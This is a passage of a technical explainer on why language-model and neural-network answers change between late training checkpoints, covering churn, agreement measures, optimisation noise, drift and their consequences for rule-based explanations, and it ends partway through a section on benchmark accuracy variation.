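# Why a neural network's predictions change between training checkpoints, and what this means for explaining it by rules

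## Checkpoints, agreement and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The weights keep changing until training stops, so even two copies saved near the end can answer the same question differently. Suppose a language model, a network that predicts text, is saved twice in the last tenth of its training, and both copies answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each gets 600 right. One question asks whether a copper wire, a glass rod, a rubber band or a wooden spoon conducts electricity best. The earlier copy picks the copper wire and the later copy picks the glass rod. The later copy must have gained a correct answer elsewhere for each one it lost, but the accuracy figure doesn't show these changes.

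The case is invented, but the pattern is common. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked a language model's answers to individual questions as it trained. The model had 13 billion weights. Many answers kept switching between right and wrong well after early training, though the study did not pair checkpoints of equal accuracy. Such changes make it harder to explain a model by a rule. The rule "When the question mentions electricity, the model picks the metal object" matches the earlier copy's answer about the copper wire but not the later copy's.

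### Training, checkpoints and seeds

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a single token this number is also known as the surprisal: a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The gradient, g, is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the batch's average loss fastest. The simplest training step moves the weights the opposite way:

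new weights = old weights − η × g

The multiplier η is the learning rate. In a typical schedule, it rises during a short warm-up and then decays, so a late step still changes the weights, but by less than an earlier step with the same gradient would.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of 14 million to 410 million weights for 143,000 steps per run, with a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve after warm-up. They saved 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 on. Between neighbouring late checkpoints, training therefore updates the weights 1,000 times and processes about two billion tokens, at about two million per step.

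A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The PolyPythias collection has ten seeds for each model size. Its training software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which texts end up side by side.

Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, pointed out that a network's answer to an example can change from right to wrong even as the loss on that example falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while the network's choice depends on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and that of a rival rises from 0.38 to 0.45. The loss drops from 0.92 to 0.87 (in natural logarithms), but the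 network now gives the wrong answer. The change was possible because the margin, the amount by which the score of the network's chosen answer exceeds that of the runner-up, was small.

The choice of test inputs also matters. In-distribution inputs come from the same kind of source as the training data, while out-of-distribution inputs differ from it in a way that matters to the task. For example, a network might be trained on quizzes whose electricity questions always ask for the best conductor and always offer exactly one metal object. A new question of this kind is in-distribution. A question asking for the best insulator is out-of-distribution, and it is the first on which "pick the metal object" and "pick the object with the right electrical property" give different answers. Training never penalised the network for following one of these rules instead of the other.

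### Other reasons why answers differ

Two answers to the same question may differ for four reasons: changed weights, a different seed, random sampling when the model writes its answer, and rounding in the computer's arithmetic. These need to be distinguished because the last two can unintentionally affect a comparison of checkpoints.

A different seed gives a different network from the first step. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured how much each random choice contributes to disagreement between runs, using an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On ordinary processors, runs that shared neither starting weights nor data order disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Disagreement was 5.7% when only the starting weights were the same, 7.9% when only the data order was the same,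 and zero when both were. Average accuracy stayed between 91.6% and 91.8% in all four settings, so it did not reveal how much the runs agreed. On graphics processors, the usual hardware for training, runs with the same starting weights and data order still disagreed on 3.7% of images, because the hardware's arithmetic was not exactly repeatable and the weights drifted apart within 100 steps.

Runs with different seeds are a useful comparison for checkpoints because they show how much networks trained with the same recipe can differ. But they can't replace checkpoints, because two checkpoints of one run share their starting weights and every update up to the earlier checkpoint, while runs with different seeds share neither the weights nor the updates.

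Sampling can change a language model's answer even when the network stays the same. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the program always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, used greedy decoding to compare checkpoints from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They still found answers that alternated between correct and incorrect, which random draws cannot explain.

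Greedy decoding leaves one more source of variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from an AI company, notes that commercial language-model services give varying outputs even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added first and then added to 1, the sum of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, then measures the effect by running fixed models greedily on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In bfloat16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at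 length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups on a 30-problem mathematics contest. With 32-bit arithmetic the deviation was zero. On a set of 500 problems it was about 1 point even in bfloat16, so the small size of the contest probably accounts for much of the 9. Long answers are especially likely to change, because one different token early on alters the context for everything after it.

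Rounding rarely changes the choice of any single token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran text through a small model first on its own and then in a batch of 32, which changes the order of the additions. In their main test, 62 of 32,640 next-token choices changed (0.19%), and all 62 had a margin below 0.05 in the model's raw scores. Only 4.3% of all choices had margins that small. Running the same text on its own a second time changed nothing. The range of margins at risk is wider in bfloat16, where the disturbance was eight times as large as in the main test's format. Even so, if an answer has a comfortable margin at both checkpoints but changes between them, the change is due to the weights. For answers near a tie, the sensible control is to run each checkpoint more than once, on the same hardware with the same batch size.

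### Churn

The most direct measure of disagreement is churn, the share of inputs on which two models or checkpoints give different answers. In 2016 Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined it for companies that regularly replace one version of a classifier with the next. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, write it for a sample of inputs as

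churn(A, B) = (number of inputs where A and B differ) / (number of inputs)

Neither definition requires two separate products. As Adam and colleagues stressed, churn also occurs between moments in the training of a single model.

Cormier and colleagues used a small example to show that the same gain in accuracy can come with very different amounts of churn. Classifier A is right on 90% of inputs and classifier B on 91%. In the best case, B keeps all of A's correct answers and corrects one more input in every hundred, so the churn is 1%. In the worst case, their errors do not overlap. Out of 100 inputs, both are then right on 81, only A is right on 9, and only B is right on 10, so the churn is 19%. The one-point gain is also much harder to confirm in the worst case, where showing that B is better requires labelling almost a thousand of the disagreements, compared with ten in the best case.

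Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn never exceeds the sum of their error rates, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove. Churn is also at least the difference in their accuracy. The two copies in the opening example are each wrong on 40% of the questions, so their churn could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

With more than two possible answers, churn also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Adam and colleagues treated these changes as benign and focused on "negative flips", in which a correct answer becomes incorrect, because those reduce users' trust. That focus is reasonable for a product, but an explanation of the model's behaviour also has to account for its wrong answers, so a change from one to another, such as from the glass rod to the rubber band, counts as much as any other.

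Watson-Daniels and colleagues connected churn to the wider problem that many models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree on individual cases. They found that the inputs on which such models disagreed often included most of those whose predictions changed when a model was updated on new data. If the same holds for checkpoints, instability would be concentrated on particular inputs and partly predictable. But their experiments concerned updated models, so they support this only by analogy.

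### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, which is one minus churn, flatters models on multiple-choice tests, since even blind guessers sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is κ = (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the raw agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model picks each option. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If both checkpoints spread their answers evenly over four options, chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. If they give the same answer to 70% of the questions, κ = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. A kappa of 0.5 would correspond to raw agreement of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5%, so the checkpoints would give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

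These figures depend on the even spread of answers. If both checkpoints picked the first option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.52, and the same 70% raw agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.38. Converting kappa into churn therefore requires knowing how the answers are distributed.

van der Wal and colleagues apply kappa in two ways. Self-consistency is the kappa between an earlier checkpoint and the last checkpoint of the same run. Inter-seed agreement is the kappa between runs that differ only in their seed, compared at the same step; in their models it ended near 0.5. Self-consistency has a gap that is easy to overlook. An answer that changes and then changes back before both of the compared checkpoints leaves the kappa as it was, however often this happens.

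### Movement from one checkpoint to the next

Total variation is a measure of that back-and-forth movement. It is the average size of the change in a score from one checkpoint to the next. For scores L₁ to Lₘ at m checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues compute

(|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |Lₘ − Lₘ₋₁|) / (m − 1)

and restrict the sum to the last 20% of checkpoints, so that the large improvements of early training do not swamp it. Accuracies of 60, 62, 59 and 61% amount to a net gain of one point, but the steps are 2, 3 and 2 points, and the total variation is about 2.3. (Probability theory has an unrelated "total variation distance" between two distributions.)

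Total variation depends on whether scores are averaged over the questions before or after taking the differences between checkpoints. The two copies at the start have equal accuracy, so the total variation of their accuracy is zero, however much their answers to individual questions changed. Scoring each question separately, as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, avoids this cancellation. For example, a question with the scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 has a total variation of 0.75, because three of its four transitions changed the result. This method still does not detect changes from one wrong answer to another, so Nishida and colleagues add an "instability score" that compares consecutive outputs directly. On questions where only an exact match counts, this score is the churn between neighbouring checkpoints.

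### Comparing probabilities

All of these measures look at the chosen answer and ignore how strongly the network favoured it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions p and q over the possible tokens s:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. It can differ sharply from churn. Suppose one checkpoint gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both checkpoints choose the same option, so there is no churn, but the divergence is 0.23 in natural-logarithm units. If the probabilities move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the prediction changes, but the divergence is below 0.001.

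Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, average this quantity over pairs of seeds and many passages of text. They prefer it to an older method, correlating the surprisals that two models assign to the same tokens, because correlation ignores the size of the differences. For example, a freshly initialised model gives nearly the same probability to every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each surprisal is close to 15.6 bits, with tiny random deviations. Two such models make almost identical predictions, but their deviations are unrelated, so the correlation is near zero.

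Two models' surprisals can also correlate almost perfectly when their probabilities are far apart. This happens when both models ignore context and only reproduce word frequencies, but one does so at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature divides every log-probability by a constant and then shifts them all by the same amount, so one model's surprisals are a linear function of the other's. Kappa, like the correlation, can be low because of noise, since two networks with almost uniform probabilities choose their answers on the basis of noise and agree only by chance. A low kappa is therefore good evidence that the networks' answers differ, but much weaker evidence that they have learned different things.

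### Rules and fidelity

A rule-based explanation describes a model's answers as the result of applying a procedure to features of the input. An example is "If the question mentions electricity, choose the metal object." The features here are the subject of the question and the material of each option, and a person can use the rule to work out the model's answer without running the model.

Such a statement may describe only the model's outputs, meaning that the model answers as the rule would, which a researcher can test by comparing answers. It may instead describe the mechanism, meaning that something inside the network detects the topic and the materials, and that these internal signals produce the choice. Matching answers cannot establish this, because a network that had memorised which objects appear near the word "electricity" in its training text might choose the copper wire every time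 without representing metal. To test the mechanism, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by altering the supposed signal for metal and checking whether the choice changes as the rule implies.

On the descriptive reading, an explanation is measured by its fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which it predicts the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A good explanation therefore has to reproduce the model's mistakes. If we treat the rule as a classifier, its fidelity is one minus the churn between it and the model. Suppose that on 200 questions about electricity the earlier copy picks the metal object 180 times, and that the metal object is the correct answer 150 times. The rule "pick the metal object" then has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 75%.

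A rule can have high fidelity and still explain little. If the same copy picks a metal object in 90% of all questions that offer one, whatever their subject, then the condition about electricity explains nothing, and "choose the metal object" would do as well. Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. If every question is about which object conducts best, "pick the metal object" and "pick the best conductor" predict the same answers and so have identical fidelity. Telling them apart requires a question about insulators. Fidelity depends on the checkpoint too, because a fixed rule gives one answer per input, so wherever two checkpoints disagree it is wrong about at least one of them.

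## Why outputs keep moving after the loss levels off

After the loss levels off, each training step still follows the gradient of a single batch. That gradient is rarely zero, even where the average gradient over all the training data is zero. The weights therefore keep moving, which can change answers with small margins. Several mechanisms could contribute, and they differ in which answers they affect and in how a lower learning rate changes their effect.

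### Noise at a fixed learning rate

The simplest case has one weight, w, and a loss of ½hw². The curvature h says how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of the best value, w = 0. The true gradient is hw, but a batch gives hw + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance s². One training step is then

new w = w − η(hw + ε) = (1 − ηh)w − ηε

Let V be the variance of w. The error does not depend on the current weight, so a step turns V into (1 − ηh)²V + η²s². The first term shrinks the old variance and the second adds new noise. V has settled when the two balance, that is, when V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s². Solving for V gives

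V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

With h = s = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.053 and a rate of 0.05 gives 0.026, so halving a small learning rate roughly halves the variance. The variance rises to 19 at a rate of 1.9 and to 199 at 1.99. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, so the weight diverges.

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives this result for any number of weights. Earlier researchers treated training as a continuous process and gave the variance as ηs²/(2h), which is accurate only when ηh is small. At ηh = 1.9, the true variance is 20 times that value.

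Once V has settled, the average loss stays flat while the weight keeps moving, because the noise adds a constant amount to the loss. That amount is ½hV, or about ηs²/4 for a small learning rate. In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the dependence on η with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 9,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate over another 1,000 steps to a range of final values. Except at the lowest values, the final loss followed the line 3.145 + 110η. At a final rate of 0.0006, the noise would account for only 0.066 of a loss of about 3.21. Below a rate of about 0.00005 the loss rose again, which they attribute to the learning rate decaying too fast for the variance to keep up.

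The loss landscape can be pictured as a river valley. Noise throws the weights from side to side between the steep walls, while slower learning carries them along the riverbed. By one estimate, about 5 million directions in GPT-2 small are steep, or 4% of the total. The rest are nearly flat, and slow learning may continue along them after the loss levels off.

The steeper a direction is, the faster the network's position along it becomes uncorrelated with its earlier position. In the one-weight model, the correlation between w now and w after k steps is (1 − ηh)ᵏ. After 1,000 steps, the usual gap between PolyPythias checkpoints, this correlation is nearly zero if ηh = 0.01 but still 0.90 if ηh = 0.0001. The positions of two neighbouring checkpoints are therefore almost independent along steep directions and strongly correlated along flat ones.

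### The edge of stability and opposing signals

A learning rate small enough to avoid the divergence at ηh = 2 early in training may not remain small enough, because the curvature h changes. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there (recounted in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, so sampling noise could not explain the oscillation.

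In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) proposed a cause that directly involves individual predictions. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, again on the full batch, and after each step picked out the training images whose loss had risen or fallen the most. These images came in pairs of opposed groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. Treating sky as evidence for "plane" lowers the loss on one group and raises it on the other by a similar amount. Near the edge of stability, one step raised the probability of "plane" for every image with sky and the next step lowered it, so the two groups' losses swung in opposite directions. Because these groups made up a small fraction of the data, the swings barely affected the overall loss until they grew large enough to cause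 a spike.

This is awkward for rule-based explanations, because the rule "sky means plane" would fit the network well at one step and worse at the next. Text has such pairs too. For example, a colon is often followed by either "the" or a new line. However, Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye, and they only conjecture the link to the edge of stability. Most of their experiments used the full batch, but the runs with small batches showed similar patterns.

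With small batches, the threshold applies to "batch sharpness", a version of the curvature measured on mini-batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) tests whether training is near this threshold by disturbing a run. If it is, pushing the run across the threshold causes a brief excursion with a spike in the loss, while pushing it the other way does not.

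### What changes under Adam

Most language models train with the optimiser Adam, which uses a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Without the averaging, Adam reduces to sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η at each step, in the direction that lowers the batch's loss. For this case, Liu, Liu and colleagues derive a settled variance of about 0.63ηs/h when the curvature is small. The variance is still proportional to the learning rate, but doubling the gradient noise s now doubles it instead of quadrupling it. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the same dependence on the noise by a different method.

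The stability threshold moves as well. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), full Adam settles where the largest curvature equals

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

β₁ sets how long the average of past gradients reaches back. At the common value of 0.9 the threshold is 19 times the plain one. It also applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling of each weight, so the raw curvature can go on rising.

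Until recently it was unclear whether language models reach this threshold, because measuring curvature in a large network takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues trained models of up to 787 million weights with AdamW, a close variant of Adam. At a given checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. In one typical case the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, while real training at that higher rate remained stable. This implies that the model had been training very close to the threshold. Most checkpoints showed this pattern, but it disappeared when the learning rate had decayed far enough or the batches were small. Oscillation at the threshold is therefore a more plausible explanation for answers that change midway through training than for those that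 change at the end of a run with a decaying rate.

Cai and colleagues also found that every run had some directions with negative curvature, where the loss bent downwards on both sides. In those directions the multiplier 1 − ηh exceeds 1 at any learning rate, so the one-weight model predicts that the weight grows without limit. But real training stayed stable, presumably because the loss bends up again further out. The formula for V holds only where the curvature is positive.

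### From moving weights to changing answers

Suppose that a question has two options, and take the score of the network's usual answer minus the score of the other. This is the margin with a sign: it turns negative when the network gives its less usual answer. As the weights move, let it vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, following a normal distribution. The chance that a checkpoint gives the less usual answer is

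p = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two independent checkpoints differ when exactly one of them gives that answer, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

| Mean margin | p | Chance that two checkpoints differ |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| μ = σ | 15.9% | 27% |
| μ = 2σ | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| μ = 3σ | 0.13% | 0.3% |

Churn therefore depends heavily on how many questions have a mean margin within one or two σ of zero. If 1,000 questions each had μ = σ and their answers changed independently of each other, two checkpoints would disagree on about 270 of them. The standard deviation of the accuracy would still be only 1.2 percentage points, because gains and losses nearly cancel.

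For small movements of the weights, the margin changes in proportion to the movement, so σ² is proportional to V and therefore to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate divides σ by √2. If the mean margin stays the same, the answer to a question that had μ = σ before the halving then changes between checkpoints 14% of the time instead of 27%.

Averaging scores across checkpoints also makes predictions more stable. The average of a question's scores over four independent checkpoints has a standard deviation of σ/2, so a question with μ = σ becomes as stable as one with μ = 2σ. Two such averages disagree 4.4% of the time, compared with 27% for two single checkpoints. Quartering the learning rate would have the same effect. Researchers often average the weights instead of the scores, which is equivalent only while the scores change roughly in proportion to the weights.

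Real checkpoints are rarely independent. If neighbours have correlation r, those two apart r² and those three apart r³, the variance of an average of four is

(σ²/16) × (4 + 6r + 4r² + 2r³)

With r = 0.5 the standard deviation is 0.72σ, and two averages taken far apart in training disagree 15% of the time. With r = 0.9 it is 0.94σ and they disagree 25% of the time, so averaging helps very little. The same correlation makes predictions look more stable than they are when neighbouring checkpoints are compared, so low churn between them may only mean that they are close together in training. For example, the answer to a question with μ = 0 changes half the time between independent checkpoints, but only 14% of the time between neighbours with r = 0.9.

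### Drift along directions that leave the loss unchanged

Large networks usually have whole surfaces of equally good weights, rather than the single fixed point considered so far, and nothing pulls the weights back when they move along such a surface. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyzes this movement in a linear network that multiplies its input by one matrix, U, and the result by another, W. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in W leaves every output unchanged. The best solutions therefore form a surface, with one point for each rotation.

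Batch noise moves the weights along this surface indirectly. On the surface, no single example's gradient has a component along it. But the noise constantly pushes the weights slightly off the surface, where the gradient does have such a component, proportional to the distance from the surface. The resulting steps along the surface are random, so they add up to a random walk. Each step's size is proportional to the learning rate η times the distance, and the mean squared distance is proportional to η, so the mean squared movement per step is proportional to η³. Halving the learning rate therefore slows the drift eightfold but only halves the mean squared distance from the surface.

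The model also predicts that the hidden representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the neurons that respond to individual Python constructs in a code-writing language model and found that this prediction failed.

In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), Pashakhanloo traced the noise to parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore. In one of the networks studied, an example disturbs a finished solution only if it contains both task-relevant and task-irrelevant parts. The drift speeds up as the irrelevant part varies more or gains dimensions. Where noise moves the weights along the surface even when they have not deviated from it, the drift rate is proportional to η² rather than η³.

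Drift can also have a consistent direction. *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) illustrates this with the loss (xy)², which is zero wherever y = 0. At x = 10, if noise pushes y to 0.1, the gradient is 20 in y and 0.2 in x, so gradient descent moves y back towards zero and also reduces x slightly. A push to y = −0.1 reduces x by the same amount. Noise in y therefore moves x steadily towards zero, where the loss rises less steeply on either side of the line y = 0.

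The same sequence appeared in small networks that learned to predict the next view of an agent walking along a corridor. The loss fell quickly and levelled off, and then, over a much longer period, more and more hidden units became inactive. After that, the only remaining change was an undirected random walk. Nearly all of the 1,151 simulations, across several tasks and learning rules, showed the slow directed phase in which units became inactive. Adam produced this phase without added noise, but with ordinary gradient descent, nothing changed after the loss had converged unless noise was added.

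In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, drift changes the hidden layer but never the output, because the rotation cancels out for every possible input. Drift can change answers only if it moves the weights in a way that keeps the training loss the same but changes the output for some inputs. For example, suppose a model scores an object as w₁ × metal + w₂ × conductor, where each feature is 1 or 0 and the two always agree in the training data. The loss then depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Graphite is a conductor but not a metal, so its score is w₂, which can change without affecting the loss if w₁ changes to keep the sum the same. Ratzon and colleagues note more generally that two networks that otherwise look identical could give different outputs on new inputs.

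In this linear example, every gradient changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so batch noise cannot alter the difference between them. It could if the features disagreed in a few training examples. The curvature along w₁ − w₂ would then be tiny instead of zero, and with ηh = 0.00001 the weights would need on the order of 100,000 steps to settle. Over any shorter stretch, their movement would be hard to distinguish from drift.

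### Interference between examples

The same batch noise can make the network worse at individual training examples. If g is the batch's gradient, gᵢ the gradient of example i, and η the learning rate, a small step changes the loss on that example by about −η(g · gᵢ). When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product g · gᵢ is negative, so the step raises the loss on example i. At a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients sum to zero, so unless all of them are zero, some must oppose others. If a batch contains mostly examples whose gradients point one way, the step undoes part of what the network had learned from examples whose gradients point the other way.

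Adam and colleagues tested how much this contributes to answers that turn from right to wrong. They trained a small image classifier on 1,000 pictures of house-number digits, using all of them at every step. In a second version, they replaced g at each step with the nearest direction that opposed no example's gradient. Both versions reached 100% training accuracy with a steadily falling loss. Sampling noise could not have caused the flips because every step used all the pictures, and the steady fall in loss rules out too large a learning rate. The two versions had similar numbers of right-to-wrong flips until about epoch 6,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The number then rose rapidly under ordinary training, while the modified version avoided many of the flips. They attribute the timing to the growing number of correct answers, since only a correct answer can turn wrong.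 Some flips remained in the modified version, and small margins account for at least part of them.

The experiment isolates interference well, but on a very small scale. Adam and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which only about 15,000 of the 50,000 training images stayed correctly classified once the network had first got them right. Reversals from right to wrong are therefore common, but this figure doesn't show how many are due to interference.

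### Sensitivity to small perturbations

Training can also amplify a small disturbance. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one randomly chosen starting weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, accuracy after three epochs was 41% in one and 31% in the other, though both ended at about 90%. Over many runs, this change produced roughly as much variation as a new random seed, and runs with different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of test images.

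Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes over training. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, perturbed one copy and trained both to the end on identical batches. They then checked whether the training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Such a rise is called a barrier, and two networks with no barrier between them lie in the same basin of low loss.

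At the start of training, perturbing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same perturbations produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through, a barrier appeared only when the perturbation was a tenth as large as the initial weights. Unlike in a textbook chaotic system, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but on two of five language tasks, the version of the language model BERT with the longest pretraining had the largest barriers.

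A network's answers can still change after training becomes stable in this sense. Kwok and colleagues note that networks without a barrier between them still differed in their internal representations, probably because such networks can perform differently on individual examples. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the random choices differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the start, and the variation shrank only gradually as they moved the split later. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen's runs received new random disturbances at every step after the split, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied only one. Two late checkpoints of a run probably share a basin but can still disagree on examples with small margins.

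### Telling the mechanisms apart

All of these mechanisms can make an answer change while the loss stays level, so churn alone cannot identify the cause. Starting from the same late checkpoint, different experiments should separate them:

| Mechanism | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a settled point | Compare checkpoints at increasing distances, then repeat at half the learning rate | Churn levels off with distance, at a lower level for the lower rate |
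| Edge of stability | Save every step, then cut the learning rate slightly | Opposed groups' scores alternate from step to step; the cut stops this until the curvature has risen again |
| Drift | Compare checkpoints at increasing distances on inputs unlike the training data | Churn keeps growing with distance while the training loss stays level |
| Interference | Repeat the steps before an answer changed, without the examples whose gradients opposed it | The answer no longer changes |
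| Sensitivity to perturbations | Perturb one of two copies slightly and train both on the same batches | The copies' answers diverge far more than the perturbation alone would explain |

An ordinary training run offers much weaker evidence, because the learning rate usually falls while the network is still learning. Weaker noise, slower drift and the completion of learning could each explain a decline in churn towards the end. Wilam therefore proposes training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one.

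## Answers that flip late in a single training run

Most evidence about late changes comes from ordinary training runs, in which researchers compare the predictions of saved checkpoints. The changes are common, but their measured size depends heavily on how researchers count them.

### Which next-token predictions are unstable

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five language models with 124 million weights each. Each model had its own starting weights and data order and trained for a million steps, about six passes through the training text. They recorded the surprisal of each of a million tokens of unseen text, given its preceding context, at 222 checkpoints per run. They measured late instability as the standard deviation of a token's surprisal over the last 25% of training. Checkpoints were up to 25,000 steps apart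 by then, so each standard deviation uses only about a dozen of them.

Frequent tokens were the most stable. Frequency explained about 25% of the variance in instability, and the token's predictability from the four tokens before it explained another 5%. Adding four more features, including context length and part of speech, raised the total only to 31.5%. Nouns varied more than verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and predictions were slightly less stable in longer contexts.

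Part of the link with frequency may come from the measure. Surprisal is logarithmic, so a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 changes it by one bit, as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.002 is hardly ever the model's top choice, so the smaller rise would rarely change a greedy answer. Tokens with high surprisal tended to be less stable (correlation 0.46), so the measure probably includes many changes that don't affect the greedy answer.

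Instability depended partly on the token and its context. A token's instability correlated at 0.65 between runs with different seeds. The learning curves were even more alike. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, and some sudden rises and falls appeared in every run. Since each run shuffled the data differently, Chang and colleagues argue that particular batches cannot explain these shared changes. They think the model can learn some things only after reaching a certain state, which every run reaches at a similar point.

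A shared rise in surprisal is therefore not random movement around a settled solution. It doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting worse, because a model can predict better overall and still give less probability to the particular token that came next. However, the comparison of curves covers all of training, and early learning probably accounts for most of their shape, so it doesn't show that the small fluctuations at the end recur from run to run.

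### Answers that alternate between right and wrong

The 13-billion-weight model that Nishida and colleagues tracked was the largest of seven. The smallest had 150 million weights, and all seven trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and source code. At each checkpoint the models took tests in nine categories, with four worked examples in the prompt. The largest model's scores kept rising and falling throughout training in every category except machine translation. Over the last 20% of checkpoints, the standard deviation of its score was only 0.6 percentage points overall, but 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions.

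Nishida and colleagues picked questions at random from three of the datasets. Some of the answers kept switching between right and wrong, while others settled.

Larger models were not reliably steadier across multiple-choice questions, school and university exams, and inference questions (which ask whether one sentence follows from another). Neither total variation nor the instability score, which compares consecutive outputs directly, fell consistently with size.

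This is weak evidence about the effect of size, since the runs differed in other ways. Models with up to 1.8 billion weights trained on batches of 512 sequences, and larger ones trained on batches of 1,024. Late in training, all of them saved a checkpoint every thousand steps, so neighbouring checkpoints were 4.2 billion tokens apart for a large model and 2.1 billion for a small one. The larger batches also made the gradients less noisy. Low ability can look like stability too, because a small model that picked the first option on every question would score zero on both measures.

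### How much the accuracy moves

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured the same kind of movement in English benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of models with about a billion weights ranged over 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints.

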